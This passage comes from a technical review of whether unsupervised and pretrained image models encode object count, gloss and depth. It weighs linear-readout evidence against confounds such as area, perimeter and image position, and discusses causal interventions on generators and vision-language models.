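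The random networks were off by about 5 when counting only squares, but by less than 0.3 when counting squares and hexagons together. Always answering half the exact total would give an error of about 5.2, if the number of each shape were evenly spread from 0 to 30. The random networks evidently measured total area and had no usable information about shape.

All four pretrained transformers brought the error for squares below 1, so training clearly helped here, though what it added could still be fairly simple. At equal area, a square has an outline about 7% longer than a hexagon's and four corners instead of six. A network that detects edges and corners could support this task, just as area and perimeter support the size task.

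Colour is different because red and blue discs occupy separate channels of the input image. The amount of red gives the number of red discs, so networks with random weights do well again. Three of the pretrained transformers did worse than their random versions, and DINOv2 failed almost completely at counting one colour. Only the masked autoencoder improved on its random version for both red and blue.

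For red discs, this improvement is too small to mean much. The masked autoencoder's error fell from 0.79 to 0.74, but AugReg's random version, which has the same architecture, had an error of 0.73. The masked autoencoder improved more on blue discs, with an error of 0.64 against 0.82 for its random version, and on both colours together, with 0.75 against 1.43.

### What the wider readout changes

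The supplement to *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)* repeats the size and colour tasks with 1,024 hidden units instead of 128. The table gives the best block's mean error for the pretrained networks.

| Task | Hidden units | AugReg | CLIP | DINOv2 | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the smaller discs | 128 | 4.22 | 8.69 | 4.80 | 1.50 |
| Only the smaller discs | 1,024 | 1.79 | 4.47 | 3.34 | 1.16 |
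| Only red discs | 128 | 1.20 | 2.41 | 6.03 | 0.74 |
| Only red discs | 1,024 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

The masked autoencoder stays ahead, but by much less. On the size task, its lead over AugReg shrinks from 2.7 discs to 0.6. DINOv2's error for red discs falls from 6.03 to 0.66, about half that of its random version, so the masked autoencoder is no longer the only network that pretraining helps on this task. DINOv2's best result comes from its first block, and its error in later blocks is still between about 3 and 6.

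Much of the masked autoencoder's lead therefore comes from how easily a small readout can use its activations, and less from how much information they contain. Ease of use is still of interest, since it is also the reason to prefer linear readouts to powerful ones. But the readout's 128 hidden units can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't. Aota and colleagues report a linear readout for ResNet-50 on single-size discs, but all their masked autoencoder results use the hidden layer, so they don't show that a linear readout can recover the count from that model's activations.

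### Other backgrounds and arrangements

Photographic backgrounds provide better evidence that pretraining matters. When every picture has a different photograph behind the discs, average brightness depends mostly on the photograph. With these backgrounds, the random transformers did about as badly as a constant guess, while all four pretrained ones had errors of about 3 or less. The masked autoencoder's error was 2.59, about 80% below that of a constant guess. To do this well, a network has to respond more to the discs than to the photograph behind them. But unless the discs also vary in size, it need not represent their number separately from their total area or outline.

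Pretraining also helped when the background was the same photograph in every picture. The masked autoencoder's error was 1.64, compared with 4.43 for the same model with random weights, but DINOv2's was lower still, at 1.39. The ranking of the pretrained models therefore depends on the task, even within one experiment.

Aota's team tested changes of arrangement only with ResNet-50. They fitted a readout to count hexagons among squares in pictures with the shapes scattered evenly, then applied it unchanged to pictures with the shapes concentrated near the centre. The mean error in the best layer rose from 0.78 to 1.03. When they fitted the readout on concentrated shapes and applied it to scattered ones, the error was 1.09. The loss of accuracy is small compared with that of the autoencoder in D'Amato's thesis, where a fixed readout failed on tightly crowded squares.

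Part of this success comes from the averaging step, which discards most information about position before the readout is applied. An alternative readout took this further by dividing the network's feature map into small blocks, applying the same formula to each, and adding up the results. With suitable blocks, the error was 0.39 on the original arrangement and about 0.5 after either change. Because this readout counts by adding local estimates, its success depends much more on local features that distinguish hexagons from squares than on the network having computed a total.

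### Does reconstruction beat other label-free training?

*Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that a linear readout can get a count from a masked autoencoder. It compares several frozen encoders by using a linear classifier to predict the number of objects in images from CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered scenes with simple solid objects. The paper also introduces a competing method, I-JEPA. Like a masked autoencoder, I-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of an image, but it predicts the activations that another encoder produces for those parts instead of their pixels.

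| Training method | Architecture | Correct counts |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | ViT-H/14 | 90.5% |
| I-JEPA | ViT-H/14 | 86.7% |
| DINO | ViT-B/8 | 86.6% |
| iBOT | ViT-L/16 | 85.7% |
| data2vec | ViT-L/16 | 85.3% |

DINO and iBOT learn partly by matching altered views of an image, while data2vec, like I-JEPA, predicts activations. Most of these comparisons are rough because the architectures differ in size. The masked autoencoder and I-JEPA can be compared more closely because both use ViT-H/14. The masked autoencoder made about 29% fewer mistakes, but it had also trained for 1,600 passes through the images, compared with 300 for I-JEPA.

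The order was reversed for object categories. A linear classifier correctly named the object in 77.2% of ImageNet photographs with the masked autoencoder and 79.3% with I-JEPA, so the masked autoencoder's advantage in counting is unlikely to come from a generally better representation. Training a model to reproduce pixels may preserve details that help with counting but matter less for naming an object. However, the table has no untrained network for comparison, and CLEVR scenes with more objects usually have more visible object surface, so a cruder cue such as the amount of surface could account for a good part of every counting score.

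Contrastive training helped less with count in the smaller networks that Cho and colleagues tested. Their AlexNet trained with SimCLR had almost the same mean error as an untrained one. But their larger networks trained without labels, including a ViT-B/16 trained with DINO, separated count from proportion better than untrained copies did.

### Two dots, three spheres and the numeral 3

A recent study asks whether pretrained networks encode a change in number in the same way for different kinds of picture. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 image encoders with pictures of dots, rendered spheres, raised fingers and handwritten digits. For each kind of picture, they proceeded as follows:

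1. They paired each picture of "two" with a picture of "three" whose activations were as similar as possible.
2. They subtracted the activations for "two" from those for "three" and averaged the differences, which gave a direction from two to three.
3. They measured how well this direction lined up with the differences for another kind of picture. A score of 1 means perfect alignment, and random pairs of pictures provided the baseline.

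Every network had a consistent direction within a single kind of picture, but fewer than half of the comparisons between kinds exceeded the baseline. The masked autoencoder's directions carried over only between dots and spheres, with scores of 0.30 and 0.34, compared with 0.52 to 0.67 within one kind of picture.

Sonthalia and colleagues treat failure to carry over from one kind of image to another as a sign of a fragmented concept. But if count means the number of objects in a scene, a model shouldn't be faulted for failing with digits, because a handwritten 3 is one object. A hand with three raised fingers is arguably one object too. The relevant comparison is between dots and spheres, where the masked autoencoder did better than DINOv3 (0.11 and 0.12) and much better than a transformer trained with category labels, whose one detectable score was 0.05.

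Of the five networks shown in detail, only CLIP and SigLIP, which learned from images and captions, had directions between two and three objects that carried over between nearly all kinds of picture. SigLIP also had the highest scores between dots and spheres, at 0.49 and 0.54. Captions contain number words, which gave these models information about number that an autoencoder lacks. CLIP still did badly at counting discs of one size in Aota's experiment, so a network can share a direction across very different images and yet be poor at estimating the number of discs.

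The result for dots and spheres is encouraging for reconstruction, but a third object also adds surface and edges to both kinds of picture, so a direction that encoded "more surface" would carry over too. The study did not test untrained networks, so we can't tell how much of the alignment comes from the architecture. When the researchers used the directions as classifiers, they also recentred them with ten labelled pictures of the new kind, so the readout was not completely fixed.

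### Back to photographs

Aota and colleagues used the third layer of ResNet-50, not the masked autoencoder, for counts in real photographs. In one test, they took its activations for ShanghaiTech, a collection of 1,198 crowd photographs, and compressed them into a two-dimensional map without using count labels. Photographs with few people lay at one end of the map and photographs with thousands at the other.

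This ordering is weak evidence of a code for number. One photograph contains 12 people and another contains 3,138, who must all appear tiny. Larger crowds fill the image with finer detail, so a measure of texture would put the photographs in much the same order. ResNet-50 had also learned from category labels, so the result cannot show what reconstruction alone would produce.

Recent systems that count objects in photographs use label-free encoders, but most of the counting happens outside the encoder. *CountingDINO* (Pacini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a counter that needs no training with count labels. A user marks examples of the object, and the counter finds similar ones using features from a self-supervised encoder. These features must distinguish objects from their surroundings, but they don't need to encode a total that can be read out.

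*Spatially-Aware Class-Agnostic Object Counting* (2026) starts from a masked autoencoder and continues its reconstruction training on photographs from FSC-147, a counting dataset. It then discards the decoder and trains the entire encoder with labels that give the objects' locations and number. The finished system's accuracy reflects both stages, so it doesn't measure how easily the count could be read from the encoder when reconstruction training ended.

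## Does a model use the count that can be read from it?

Fitting a readout does not change the model. A successful readout shows that the count can be calculated from the activations, but the model's later layers may not calculate it. For example, in Huang and Chang's shape-counting network, replacing activations from which the count could be read did not change the network's answer.

An autoencoder could easily have the same gap. Its decoder needs the position and size of every square to draw it, and once it has those, it doesn't need a separate record of the total. It could redraw the picture perfectly without using the direction that a readout uses to get the count.

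### Moving and removing a count direction

To find out whether a decoder uses a count direction, researchers have to change the code and look at the picture that comes out. Let z be the code of a picture. One test moves the code:

1. Encode a picture and note how many objects it shows.
2. Choose a direction d, scaled so that one step along it raises the readout's estimate by one object.
3. Take k steps, which gives the new code z′ = z + kd.
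4. Decode z′ and count the objects in the resulting picture, without using the readout.
5. Measure the objects' size, total area and spacing as well, and repeat the test with random directions that change the code by the same amount.

If the decoder treats d as a count, k steps should add about k objects, and the random directions should not.

The readout's weights are usually a poor choice of direction for changing the activations. In the earlier example, one activation equals N + 10p and another equals p, where N is the number of dots and p is the proportion that are white. The readout multiplies these activations by 1 and −10. The smallest change that raises its estimate by one dot follows these weights, so it also lowers p by about 0.1, which amounts to turning a tenth of the dots from white to black. Adding 1 to the first activation alone raises N by one and leaves p unchanged. Researchers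 can find this direction by subtracting the average code for N dots from the average code for N + 1, provided the two sets of pictures don't differ in other ways.

The other test removes the direction. If w is the list of readout weights, N̂ the estimate for a picture and N̄ the average count, the new code is

z′ = z − w(N̂ − N̄)/|w|².

The readout is now the average count, N̄, for every picture. If the decoder depends on this direction, the counts in the redrawn pictures should move towards N̄. If the redrawn pictures keep their original counts, the decoder is using information about the count from the rest of the code.

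D'Amato and colleagues generated pictures with chosen counts by sampling codes fitted to each labelled count, which does not test the readout's direction. Cho and colleagues removed count and proportion directions, but only from the activations they passed to another readout.

### Six dots in, four to nine out

Other researchers have studied the output of image generators directly. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) tested whether a generator produces the same number of objects as its training pictures when they all show exactly that number. Their main experiments used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a second network learns to tell these from the training pictures. The generator is trained to make them harder to tell apart. The training pictures showed either coloured dots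 or computer-rendered solids, and three people counted the objects in the generated pictures.

After training on images of six dots, the GAN drew between four and nine. Its counts centred on six, with a slight upward bias, and larger training counts gave a wider spread. Variational autoencoders behaved similarly. After training on exactly three objects, both kinds of model typically drew two to five. When trained on pictures of either two or four objects, the models most often drew three, a count absent from the training set.

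General imprecision in generating images can't explain this, because when the researchers fixed the size or position of a disc instead, the generated discs hardly varied in the property that was fixed.

The models clearly did not keep the number of dots fixed, but this is weak evidence about whether a model uses a count code. If every picture has six dots, the count does not help distinguish one picture from another, so training does not favor encoding it. A variational autoencoder also generates pictures from random codes, which may differ from the codes of all real pictures. It could therefore reproduce a picture of six dots accurately and still generate new pictures with seven.

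*Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) describes a GAN that kept to six dots. During training, its second network also learned to reject pictures of four, five and seven dots. The generator could evidently keep the number constant, and ordinary training had not penalised small deviations enough. However, the modified training requires someone to sort pictures by count.

Diffusion models are closer to reconstruction, because they learn to recover an image after noise has been added to it. To generate a new image, they start from pure noise and remove it in steps. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained such models without captions on three sets of images, each with a rule about number. Images in the first set had at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, those in the second had at most one mug, one apple and one clock, and those in the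 third showed hands with five fingers. Even with 1,000 denoising steps, 0.6%, 5.0% and 10.8% of the generated images, respectively, broke the rule.

With a faster sampling method, raising the number of steps from 25 to 100 improved the images but not the finger counts. The share of hands too malformed to count fell from 18.1% to 10.6%, while the share of countable hands with the wrong number of fingers stayed at about 16%.

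### Steering the number of dots

The standard way to test what part of a code controls is to vary it while holding the rest constant. *InfoGAN* (2016) introduced a GAN suited to this test. An additional network has to recover a few of the generator's input numbers from the finished image, so each must have a visible effect. In a model trained on handwritten digits, changing one of these inputs changed which digit appeared, and changing another rotated it. Varying the inputs of an ordinary GAN in the same way produced changes with no clear meaning.

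Zanetti, Testolin and colleagues (2019), in *Numerosity Representation in InfoGAN*, looked for an input that would control count. They trained some models without labels and others with partial labels. They proposed that count would emerge as a separate factor only if training cancelled out the other ways the images varied. This makes sense, because InfoGAN's training rewards any visible change that the additional network can recover, whether in size, position or number.

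Boccato, Testolin and Zorzi (2021) wrote in *Learning Numerosity Representations with Transformers* that InfoGAN still seemed unable to learn a fully separate representation of count. They instead used a transformer that draws a 32 × 32 pixel image one pixel at a time, with each pixel depending on those already drawn. Before the first pixel, the model receives a start vector, a list of learned numbers shared by all training images with the same count. The experiment therefore uses count labels, but only as names, since they don't indicate that three comes between two and four.

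The researchers trained the model on 16,000 pictures of one to eight white dots and generated 64 pictures from each start vector. The model almost always drew the right number of dots for one and two, but often drew one too many or too few for larger numbers. With a second training set, in which dot sizes varied and the average total area of the dots was the same at every count, it was sometimes off by as many as three dots.

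They then moved the start vector. In a model that had never encountered pictures of two dots, the average of the vectors for one and three always produced exactly two. The same method worked for four and six dots, though less reliably. In another model, trained on no more than five dots, they extended the line from four to five:

s = w₅ + α(w₅ − w₄),

where w₄ and w₅ are the start vectors for four and five dots. With α = 1, the model reliably drew six dots, although the extra one was sometimes squashed. With α = 0.5, it drew five or six about equally often. Larger steps did not reliably produce seven.

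Moving along a count direction can thus change the number of objects that a generator draws, even to a number absent from training. But the start vector serves only to distinguish the counts, so the model was almost certain to use it. Training also put the vectors roughly in order of count along their first principal component, and the model still drew accurate numbers when the researchers kept only that component. However, because the pictures showed equal dots, a direction that simply increased the amount of white would have had the same effect.

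### Models that learn from captions

Large text-to-image models learn from images paired with captions, which often contain number words, so drawing the requested number of objects doesn't show what a model can learn from reconstruction alone. These models' mistakes are still informative, because they show that a number word in the prompt can have only loose control over how many objects appear in the image.

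In *Visual Enumeration is Challenging for Large-scale Generative AI*, Testolin, Hou and Zorzi (2024) asked three such models to draw one to ten apples, people, butterflies or dots, and generated 50 images per request. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the right number 33.3% of the time, DALL-E 2 38.7% and DALL-E 3 47.7%. DALL-E 3 made some mistakes even with four objects or fewer. Its errors grew in proportion to the number requested in all four categories, as errors in human estimates do.

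Newer models had improved on these results by 2025. In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o averaged 71% accuracy when asked to generate images of one to ten objects, with each number weighted equally. It made no mistakes for up to three objects but was right only 12.5% of the time for ten. FLUX.1 [pro], a diffusion model, averaged 57%.

The same paper includes a causal test of what determines the number of objects, using a related FLUX model that the researchers had trained further on pictures of 1 to 50 objects. They combined each of 100 patterns of starting noise with 3,000 prompts, to vary the prompt while keeping the noise constant. Each pattern tended to put objects in the same places whatever the prompt, and produced some numbers of objects more often than others. When they instead trained the model with noise that marked a place for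 each requested object, its accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%.

Because the researchers' program chose the right number of places, that improvement suggests that the number of objects in the picture mostly follows from the layout, not that the model had learned to count. An autoencoder's decoder may work similarly, since it also needs to place each object.

### Counts that a model fails to report

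Vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model, answer questions about images in words. Most of them do not learn by reconstructing images, but they are the clearest case of a count that a probe can read but the model cannot output.

In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on 10,800 artificial images of 1 to 100 objects. The models had to choose among 12 possible counts, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 16% for InternVL3-1B to 84% for Qwen3VL-8B. The researchers also fitted linear probes to each layer and could read the count from early layers of the image encoder in both strong and weak models. In the language model that follows the encoder, the stronger models kept the count readable, while the weaker ones largely lost it towards the output.

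The probes may have relied on something simpler than number, such as total area. The researchers fitted them on dots of constant size, so area rose in proportion to count. Above seven, each of the 12 counts was at least 35% larger than the one before, so a rough measure of area would have been enough to tell them apart. The researchers describe this evidence as correlational.

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones on Go boards, using images with up to 49 stones and text with up to 99 characters to count. The model's answers were always wrong for boards with 50 or more stones, but a probe still recovered the correct number for up to 120 stones. When the researchers masked the activations for one to five stones on boards within the training range, the model's answer fell by exactly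 that number.

The masking shows that the model's answers depend on the activations that the probe reads. But the probe only detects whether there is a stone at one position, and the researchers got the count by adding up its 361 outputs. The result shows that the model uses information about individual stones, but not that it stores a total.

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave Qwen2.5-VL pictures of one to nine shapes and asked how many there were. Their score averages the rise in probability of the answer that the patch should produce and the fall in probability of the original answer. A score of 0 means no effect, and the maximum is 1.

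Swapping the image activations between two pictures with different counts gave a score of 0.57, while swapping the question activations gave 0.03. The count that determines the answer therefore comes from the image part of the input, as expected. The image swap also transfers everything else about the picture, so it does not isolate the count.

Hasani and colleagues ran a more specific test, which comes close to moving a model's activations along a count direction. They averaged the activations for objects at each position in the counting order, such as third and sixth, then added the difference between two of these averages to the activations for a single object. The model's answer shifted towards the intended number, with scores of 0.47, 0.62, 0.33 and 0.25 for shifts of one to four. A direction related to number therefore affects the answer, though less reliably for shifts of three or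 four. This direction may reflect a learned procedure for going through items in order, rather than a number sense that takes in a whole scene at once.

### What an intervention can miss

If shifting a model's activations along a direction changes the output as predicted, later processing must respond to that direction. Reading the count from the activations cannot establish this. A failure to change the output is harder to interpret, because a representation may hold the same information in several places. If a decoder averages two copies of the count, erasing one only halves the count's effect on the output. If the decoder works out the layout from the objects' positions instead, erasing both copies may have no effect.

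Large changes to the code can make a model seem to use the count when it doesn't. They may produce a code unlike that of any real picture, and the decoder may then draw extra blobs because it is malfunctioning. The evidence is more trustworthy when the change is small, or when changes of the same size in random directions don't have the same effect.

An intervention based on a readout of count also has that readout's confounds, because adding an object adds area and outline too. For example, ten squares with sides of 20 pixels have a total perimeter of 800 pixels. If researchers move the picture's code along the direction used to read count until the total perimeter doubles, the new picture should show 20 squares of the same size if that direction represents count, but it could also show ten squares with sides of 40 pixels if the direction represents perimeter.

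The autoencoder that D'Amato and colleagues trained is not ideal for this comparison, because it learned from pictures in which the squares were smaller when there were more of them. Training on the 2012 pictures, in which total area varied independently of count, would allow a cleaner test.

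## Which other summary statistics do unsupervised image models acquire?

Researchers have also tested whether image models trained without labels represent gloss, the shine from mirror-like reflections, and depth, the distance from the camera to each part of a scene. Gloss can be a single number for a picture of one surface, as count is for a picture of dots. Depth varies across a scene, so it is a map rather than a summary statistic in the strict sense. The tests are still much the same, and for each quantity there is a simpler measurement that a readout could rely on instead.

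### Gloss in a code of ten numbers

A glossy surface reflects its surroundings, so its appearance depends on lighting and shape as well as material. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, tested whether a network could learn to separate these causes from images alone. They rendered 10,000 images of a bumpy sheet seen from above, about half low-gloss and half high-gloss. Colour, bump height and camera position varied at random, and each image used one of six lighting environments, such as a beach or a church.

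The researchers trained ten copies of a network called a PixelVAE, which has two parts. An encoder turns each 128 × 128-pixel colour image into a code of ten numbers. A second network then predicts the image one pixel at a time, using the code and the preceding pixels. Training raises the probability the network assigns to the real pixels. This is close to reconstruction, but the preceding pixels already contain much of the local detail, so the code is most useful if it describes the image as a whole.

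A linear classifier fitted to an unsupervised network's codes for 7,500 images distinguished high from low gloss in 99.3% of new images. A network trained with gloss labels scored 99.4% on the same test. Lighting and bump height were easier to decode from the networks trained without labels than from those trained to classify gloss, a task that did not require preserving that information.

When the researchers instead mapped the images directly from their pixels, using several standard methods, glossy and matte surfaces were mixed together.

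Gloss was unusually prominent in these images because the surfaces came in two clearly different kinds. Storrs and colleagues therefore trained more networks on other image sets and tested how well a linear classifier could read gloss from the networks' codes for the original images. Accuracy was 96.7% after training on images whose gloss varied continuously, and 91.4% after training on a more varied set, with ten new surface shapes in 50 new lighting environments. The result therefore does not depend on having two kinds of surface.

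### The same mistakes as people

Twenty people rated the gloss of 50 new images on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers compared these ratings with each image's distance from the classifier's boundary in the ten-number code. This distance explained 84% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 40% for the labelled network. The true reflectance, which the researchers had set, explained 73%.

Every other model tested predicted the ratings less well than the true reflectance did. These included features from an object classifier, 1,350 hand-designed texture measurements, compressed pixels and the skewness of the brightness values. Another was a simpler autoencoder with a code of 4,096 numbers, trained only to reproduce its input. Reconstruction alone was therefore not enough to match people's judgements this closely. The simpler autoencoder differs from the PixelVAE in architecture, loss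 and code size, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered.

People also make consistent mistakes about gloss, such as usually seeing the same material as glossier when its surface is bumpier. Storrs and colleagues made 20 sequences of seven images in which only the height of the bumps changed, and asked people which image in each pair looked glossier. The PixelVAE predicted the pattern of mistakes with a median R² of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for the texture measurements. The network trained with labels scored −1.45, which is worse than predicting the average for every image.

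The researchers chose sequences on which the labelled and unlabelled networks disagreed. This choice makes it easier to tell which network resembles people more, but the difference may be smaller on ordinary images.

The main comparison does not include an untrained network. The closest substitutes are three PixelVAE variants, out of 14 trained with different settings, that failed to learn because of poor learning rates. The other 11 all predicted people's judgements better than every variant trained with labels, but these three did not. Successful training therefore seems to matter, though a network whose training failed is not the same as one with random weights.

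Even a very small network can also learn to make human-like mistakes. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) collected gloss judgements from 295 people for 3,888 images of objects in varied lighting. The judgements had a correlation of only 0.52 with true reflectance, but each person's answers typically had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of the others'. A network with a single 15-pixel-wide filter, trained on these judgements, predicted people's judgements of new images with a correlation of 0.65. A much deeper network trained on true reflectance estimated reflectance with a correlation of about 0.9, but its correlation with people's judgements was below 0.5.

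These networks all learned from labels, so their results are not evidence of what unsupervised training produces. But the single filter makes many of the mistakes that people make even though it mainly detects bright spots and diagonal streaks, so a model can share those mistakes without having separated material from lighting and shape.

### Gloss or highlights?

Highlights are cues to gloss, much as area and outline are cues to the number of objects. A glossier surface usually has highlights that cover more of it, stand out more and have sharper edges. Storrs and colleagues measured these three properties and could predict them from the PixelVAE's code with an average R² of 0.71. Weakening any one of them in an image lowered the network's gloss value.

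They then shifted the highlights sideways, out of line with the bumps. People see highlights as gloss only if they fit the shape of the surface, but the shift had no measurable effect on the network's gloss value. The network's code therefore depends on how the highlights look rather than on the surface property that causes them. Storrs and colleagues suspect that single still images of one kind of surface contain too little information about three-dimensional shape for the network to learn that highlights must fit the surface.

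This test is stronger than most tests for count because it uses cases where the simpler measurement does not match the property itself. An equivalent test for count would use pictures in which the area-corrected perimeter gives the wrong number of objects.

The direction that the gloss classifier uses also affects the images the network generates. The researchers moved the codes of glossy and matte images along this direction in small steps and had the network generate a new image at each step. When people sorted these images by gloss, their order closely followed the steps. This kind of causal evidence is missing for count in autoencoders. However, it doesn't show that the code represents gloss as such, because stronger highlights would make the images look glossier either way.

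Results are less tidy for more complex objects. *Towards latent representations of gloss in complex stimuli using unsupervised learning* (Guerrero-Viu, Serrano and colleagues, 2023) used realistic shapes, such as a rabbit and a Buddha, with more than 300 measured materials. The learned code grouped the images mainly by shape and then by lighting. The order was reasonably close to perceived gloss only among images with the same shape and lighting. The neat separation in the earlier experiment was probably due in part to its surfaces all looking much alike.

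### Depth and foreground in an image generator

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for representations of depth in the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion. The model combines a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, with a diffusion network that works on the compressed images. The diffusion network learned from images with captions, so the model is not purely unsupervised.

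The researchers generated images in 15 denoising steps and kept 617, using 246 to fit linear readouts and 371 to test them. At each location, one readout estimated depth from a weighted sum of the network's activations, and another classified the location as foreground object or background. The readouts were scored against estimates from two other networks, MiDaS for depth and TRACER for foreground, rather than against measurements.

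For foreground, the score is the Dice coefficient,

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where A is the predicted object region and B is the region that TRACER found. It is 1 when the two coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. For depth, the score is the root-mean-square error, on a relative scale.

| Network | Step | Foreground (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion network | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
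| Diffusion network | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Diffusion network with random weights | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Most of the information is present by step 5, when the picture still looks like noise. MiDaS could not estimate depth from the unfinished pictures until step 11. The comparison somewhat favors the diffusion network, because it also receives the text prompt, which often names the main object.

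The autoencoder is the most relevant model for the question of reconstruction, because it is trained to compress images and redraw them. Even when the picture was finished, its depth error was 0.84, not far below the 0.95 of the diffusion network with random weights. Foreground was much easier to read. The comparison did not include an autoencoder with random weights, but the result gives little reason to think that learning to redraw images makes depth linearly readable.

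The random network's foreground score of 0.30 is a weak baseline. In a later test, the researchers shifted each object region by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, and the shifted regions still had a median Dice coefficient of 0.46 with the originals. To overlap itself that much, a square object would have to be about 330 pixels wide and fill two fifths of the picture. For objects of that size, labeling the entire picture as foreground would score about 0.58. The trained network's score of 0.85 is still far better, but its lead over the random network exaggerates what training added.

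Chen and colleagues used the shifted regions to test whether changing the activations would change the picture. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations until the frozen readout showed the object in its new place, and the network then finished the picture. The objects in the new pictures matched the shifted regions with a median Dice coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. The same procedure with depth maps reduced the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

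The researchers did not report random changes of the same size as a control. Random changes could spoil a picture, but they would be very unlikely to move an object to a chosen place, so moving an object this way is good evidence that the network uses the information the readouts detect. It remains uncertain how the network acquired this information. Captions name objects, which may have helped the network separate them from their backgrounds.

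### How much depth comes from height in the image?

In most photographs, things near the bottom are closer than things near the top, so a readout can estimate depth fairly well from position alone. Chen and colleagues did not fit a readout to position, so it is unclear how much of their result depends on this pattern.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, tested how well scene depth could be read from a vision transformer trained to classify photographs. For indoor scenes, a linear readout was off by 0.875 metres on average with the trained network and by about 1.07 metres with random weights, so training lowered the error by only about 18%. Sanghavi attributes the random network's good performance to height in the image, which the readout can use because a vision transformer adds a position signal to every patch before its first layer.

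Sanghavi also removed the direction that the readout uses and found that the error rose by 49% to 165%. The error had to rise, because without that direction the same readout gives the same answer for every patch. Fitting a new readout after the removal would have shown whether other directions also carry information about depth.

In one language model, much of the information about where places lie in the world was already in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, just as some of the depth in a photograph is already in the position signal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compared linear readouts of location from the trained model with readouts from 100 versions that kept its embeddings but had random weights in every later block. The trained blocks improved the readout only slightly, although the difference was far too consistent to be chance.

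*DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 pretrained networks and provides the most direct evidence about reconstruction. One of its tests estimated depth in indoor photographs with a linear readout of the last layer. The score was the share of pixels for which the ratio between estimated and true depth was below 1.25.

| Network | How it was trained | Pixels with accurate depth |
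|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 44.2% |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in hidden parts of an image | 56.4% |
| CroCo | Filling in hidden parts with the help of a second view | 68.0% |
| ViT | Naming objects, with labels | 70.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Removing noise, with captions | 74.6% |
| DINOv2 | Mainly matching views of an image, without labels | 87.8% |

The masked autoencoder ranked third from last among the 20 networks on depth, although it had led several of the comparisons for count. Success with one quantity is evidently a poor predictor of success with another. But the masked autoencoder's last layer is poorly suited to linear readouts in general. A linear classifier on that layer named the object in only 26.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 68.7% for the ViT, so depth may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

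CroCo's higher score suggests that the details of the reconstruction task matter. A second view of a scene differs from the first in ways that depend on how far away everything is, so depth information helps the model fill in the missing parts. But CroCo was also trained on different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the second view.

Danier and colleagues did not test untrained networks, but they controlled for position in separate tests of the cues people use to judge depth. One test used a network's features to predict which of two regions on a textured plane was closer. The researchers flipped the pictures at random so that the higher region was not always the farther one. With a nonlinear readout, accuracy was 70.0% for the masked autoencoder, 83.5% for Stable Diffusion and 92.4% for CroCo, compared with 50% for guessing. These networks therefore carry some information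 about depth that does not come from height in the image.

Work on DINOv2 suggests the same, although DINOv2 did not learn by reconstructing images. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) identifies three main groups of features that support DINOv2's depth estimates: converging lines, shadows, and changes in the fineness of texture.

### Averages, variability and relations

People can summarise a set of objects in several ways besides counting them. *Value associations bias ensemble perception* describes an experiment by Ariely in which people saw up to 16 circles of different sizes for half a second. They judged the average size to within about 4%, but could not tell whether a particular circle had been in the picture. *Comparing explicit and implicit ensemble perception* reports that people can also summarise average orientation, brightness, colour and position, as well as variance. People do not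 seem to derive count and average size from each other, as the title of *The numerosity and mean size of multiple objects are perceived independently* indicates.

Some experiments on count also give evidence about object size in reconstruction-trained models. In the deep belief networks that Testolin and colleagues studied, a linear readout of dot size improved with training. In the autoencoder that D'Amato and colleagues trained, the codes for squares of five fixed sizes formed five separate bands. But all the objects in each picture were the same size, so neither result shows that a model can average different sizes.

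A test of whether a model represents average size would have to vary the number of objects and their total area independently. If every picture has the same number of objects, average size is proportional to total area, so a readout could predict it from the amount of white in the picture.

Variability has a similar problem. For squares with total area A and total perimeter P, the relative spread v of the side lengths satisfies

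v² = 16AN/P² − 1.

Even when count and total area are fixed, a readout of variability in size could be a readout of total perimeter. For example, nine equal squares with a total area of 108 have a total perimeter of about 125, while one square with a side of 10 and eight with sides of 1 have the same count and total area but a perimeter of 72. Similarly, a readout of average orientation could be a readout of the overall mix of edge directions, which a few filters can measure without separating one line from another.

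The proportion of one colour, which Cho and colleagues tested in networks not trained by reconstruction, also depends on more than one total. Relations such as "same" and "different" are harder still for a linear readout. Suppose a picture has one shape on the left and one on the right, each either a circle or a square. A weighted sum of pixels adds a score for the left shape, a or b, to a score for the right shape, c or d:

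| Picture | Relation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, circle | Same | a + c |
| Square, square | Same | b + d |
| Circle, square | Different | a + d |
| Square, circle | Different | b + c |

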